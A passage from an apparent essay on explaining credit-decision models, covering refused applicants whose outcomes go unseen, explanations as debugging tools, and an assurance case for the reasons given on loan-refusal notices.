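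The comparison with medicine is weaker than it looks, because a patient takes a drug for her own benefit, while a lender refuses an applicant for its own. The applicant gains nothing from learning that the lender's model is right 95% of the time. Applicants would still have reason to want explanations from a system that was always accurate, although Afroogh and colleagues think that nobody would need them in practice. An applicant who was correctly refused would want to know how to qualify next time, and United States law would still entitle her to reasons. Accuracy alone also could not show that those reasons were true.

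Average results also hide errors in rare cases. Suppose a lender makes 100,000 decisions a year, 20 of them about recently arrived refugees. If its error rate for refugees is 15% instead of the usual 5%, it will make three mistakes about them instead of one. The two extra mistakes could easily be chance, and they would add only 0.002 percentage points to the overall error rate.

#### Applicants whose outcomes nobody sees

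A more serious gap is that a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Suppose 10,000 people apply, and the lender approves 7,000, of whom 5% default. It has turned away 1,800 good borrowers if 40% of the 3,000 refused applicants would have defaulted, and 2,700 if only 10% would have. The lender's records would be the same in both cases. A model that wrongly penalises some group could therefore do so for years without the error showing in the lender's results.

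Baesens and colleagues list drawing conclusions about refused applicants as an established challenge in credit modelling. This problem can also affect the reasons given on a notice. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) examines how the comparison behind such reasons changes when a lender uses repayment data only from accounts it opened.

The most direct remedy is to lend to a random sample of the people the model would refuse. If the lender approved 300 of them and 20% defaulted, it would know their true default rate to within about 5 percentage points. At a loss of £3,000 per default, the test would cost £180,000, less whatever the lender earned on the other loans. It could also leave 60 people with debts they couldn't repay, so the lender should keep the loans small and exclude the riskiest applicants, although it would then learn nothing about the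 people it excluded.

Appeals provide some evidence about refused applicants at lower cost, but only about those who appeal. Someone who receives a plausible but false reason for a refusal may see no point in appealing, so a lender with misleading notices could receive fewer appeals than one with accurate notices.

### Explanations as a way to find faults

Outcome tests can show that a model fails without showing why, and explanations are often useful then. Rudin describes how Zech and colleagues found that a network for reading chest X-rays had picked up on the word "portable", which appears on images from one type of machine. The network could do well in the hospitals that supplied its training data and badly in one with different equipment. Rudin thinks even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed the problem.

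Biecek and Samek distinguish between explanations that justify a model to the people it affects and explanations that help developers question it. They want more research on the second kind, and recommend examining a model with several methods because each may reveal something different. They think Rudin's criticism applies mainly to the first kind. Afroogh and colleagues also accept that explanation tools are valuable for debugging, though they would rather not call the results explanations.

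A developer can confirm a suspected fault without trusting the explanation that suggested it. If a feature attribution ranks postcode highly, she can change the postcode on some applications and see whether the decisions change. A false alarm takes her an afternoon to rule out. She may have to troubleshoot both the model and the explanation, as Rudin points out, but testing the model directly will usually show which is at fault.

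An explanation that reveals no fault is much weaker evidence. Suppose one in five models has a serious fault, and a tool reveals half of these faults with no false alarms. If the tool finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls from 20% to 11%, which is useful to know but a poor basis for certifying the model. The chance would fall by less if the firm could choose which explanations to show.

### An assurance case for a credit notice

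Engineers have long written assurance cases to argue that systems such as aircraft and railways are safe enough to use. They start with a specific claim, divide it into smaller claims that would together justify it, and link each smaller claim to evidence. John McDermid, Yan Jia and colleagues at the University of York have proposed using explanations as some of the evidence in such cases for medical AI. An explanation then has to support a particular step in the argument rather than persuade people to trust the whole system.

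For a credit notice, the main claim might be that the stated reasons are the principal reasons for each refusal by a lender's current personal-loan model. The claim should also say that the notices are for applicants, because explainability depends on the audience.

| The lender must show that | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| It has a defensible rule for which reasons are principal | A written rule, with legal reasons, from before the tests | The law does not settle how to rank factors that interact |
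| It tested the model that made the decisions | Access to the live model and a log of the version behind each refusal | A supplier may change the model without notice |
| The notices follow the rule | Reruns of randomly chosen refusals, with separate results for groups such as the self-employed | The sample may contain few unusual applicants |
| They still follow it after changes | New tests whenever someone changes the model, data, explanation software or wording | The mix of applicants may change gradually |
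| It will hear about mistakes | Complaints, successful appeals and corrections to credit files | People with plausible false reasons may not complain |
| Someone will act on them | A named manager who can suspend automatic refusals | The manager may be under pressure to keep lending |

Suppose the lender's rule counts a reason as principal if correcting it alone would have led to approval. The applicant's principal reasons are then short history and high credit use, and a notice that lists missed payments and inquiries fails the third test. If the rule instead ranks factors by their Shapley values, the same notice passes. But the lender now has to defend that rule to its lawyers and regulator, and any disagreement about what counts as a principal reason should be resolved with them.

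A readable model also makes it much easier to check that the notices follow the rule. A formal explanation could support a rule based on which problems guarantee a refusal. Low default rates do not belong in this case because they support a different claim, that the lender's approvals were sound.

A case can fail because small doubts add up. If the lender were 95% sure of each of the six claims in the table, and the doubts were independent, it would be only about 74% sure that all six were true. It should therefore spend its money on the weakest claim, even if another is easier to test. For a model bought from a supplier, the weakest claim may be the one about access. The Federal Reserve notes that suppliers may withhold code, data or methods, but it still expects banks to understand the models they buy and monitor the results.

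The lender will usually write the assurance case itself, and it wants the case to succeed. Like an explanation, an assurance case can be plausible and wrong. The Federal Reserve's guidance calls for "effective challenge" by people with enough expertise to find problems, enough independence to report them and enough standing to get them fixed. These reviewers should try to refute the case, for example by looking for a refused applicant whose notice breaks the lender's own rule. The lender should also decide in advance which results would make it suspend automatic refusals, because waiting for the results would make it easier to find reasons to continue.
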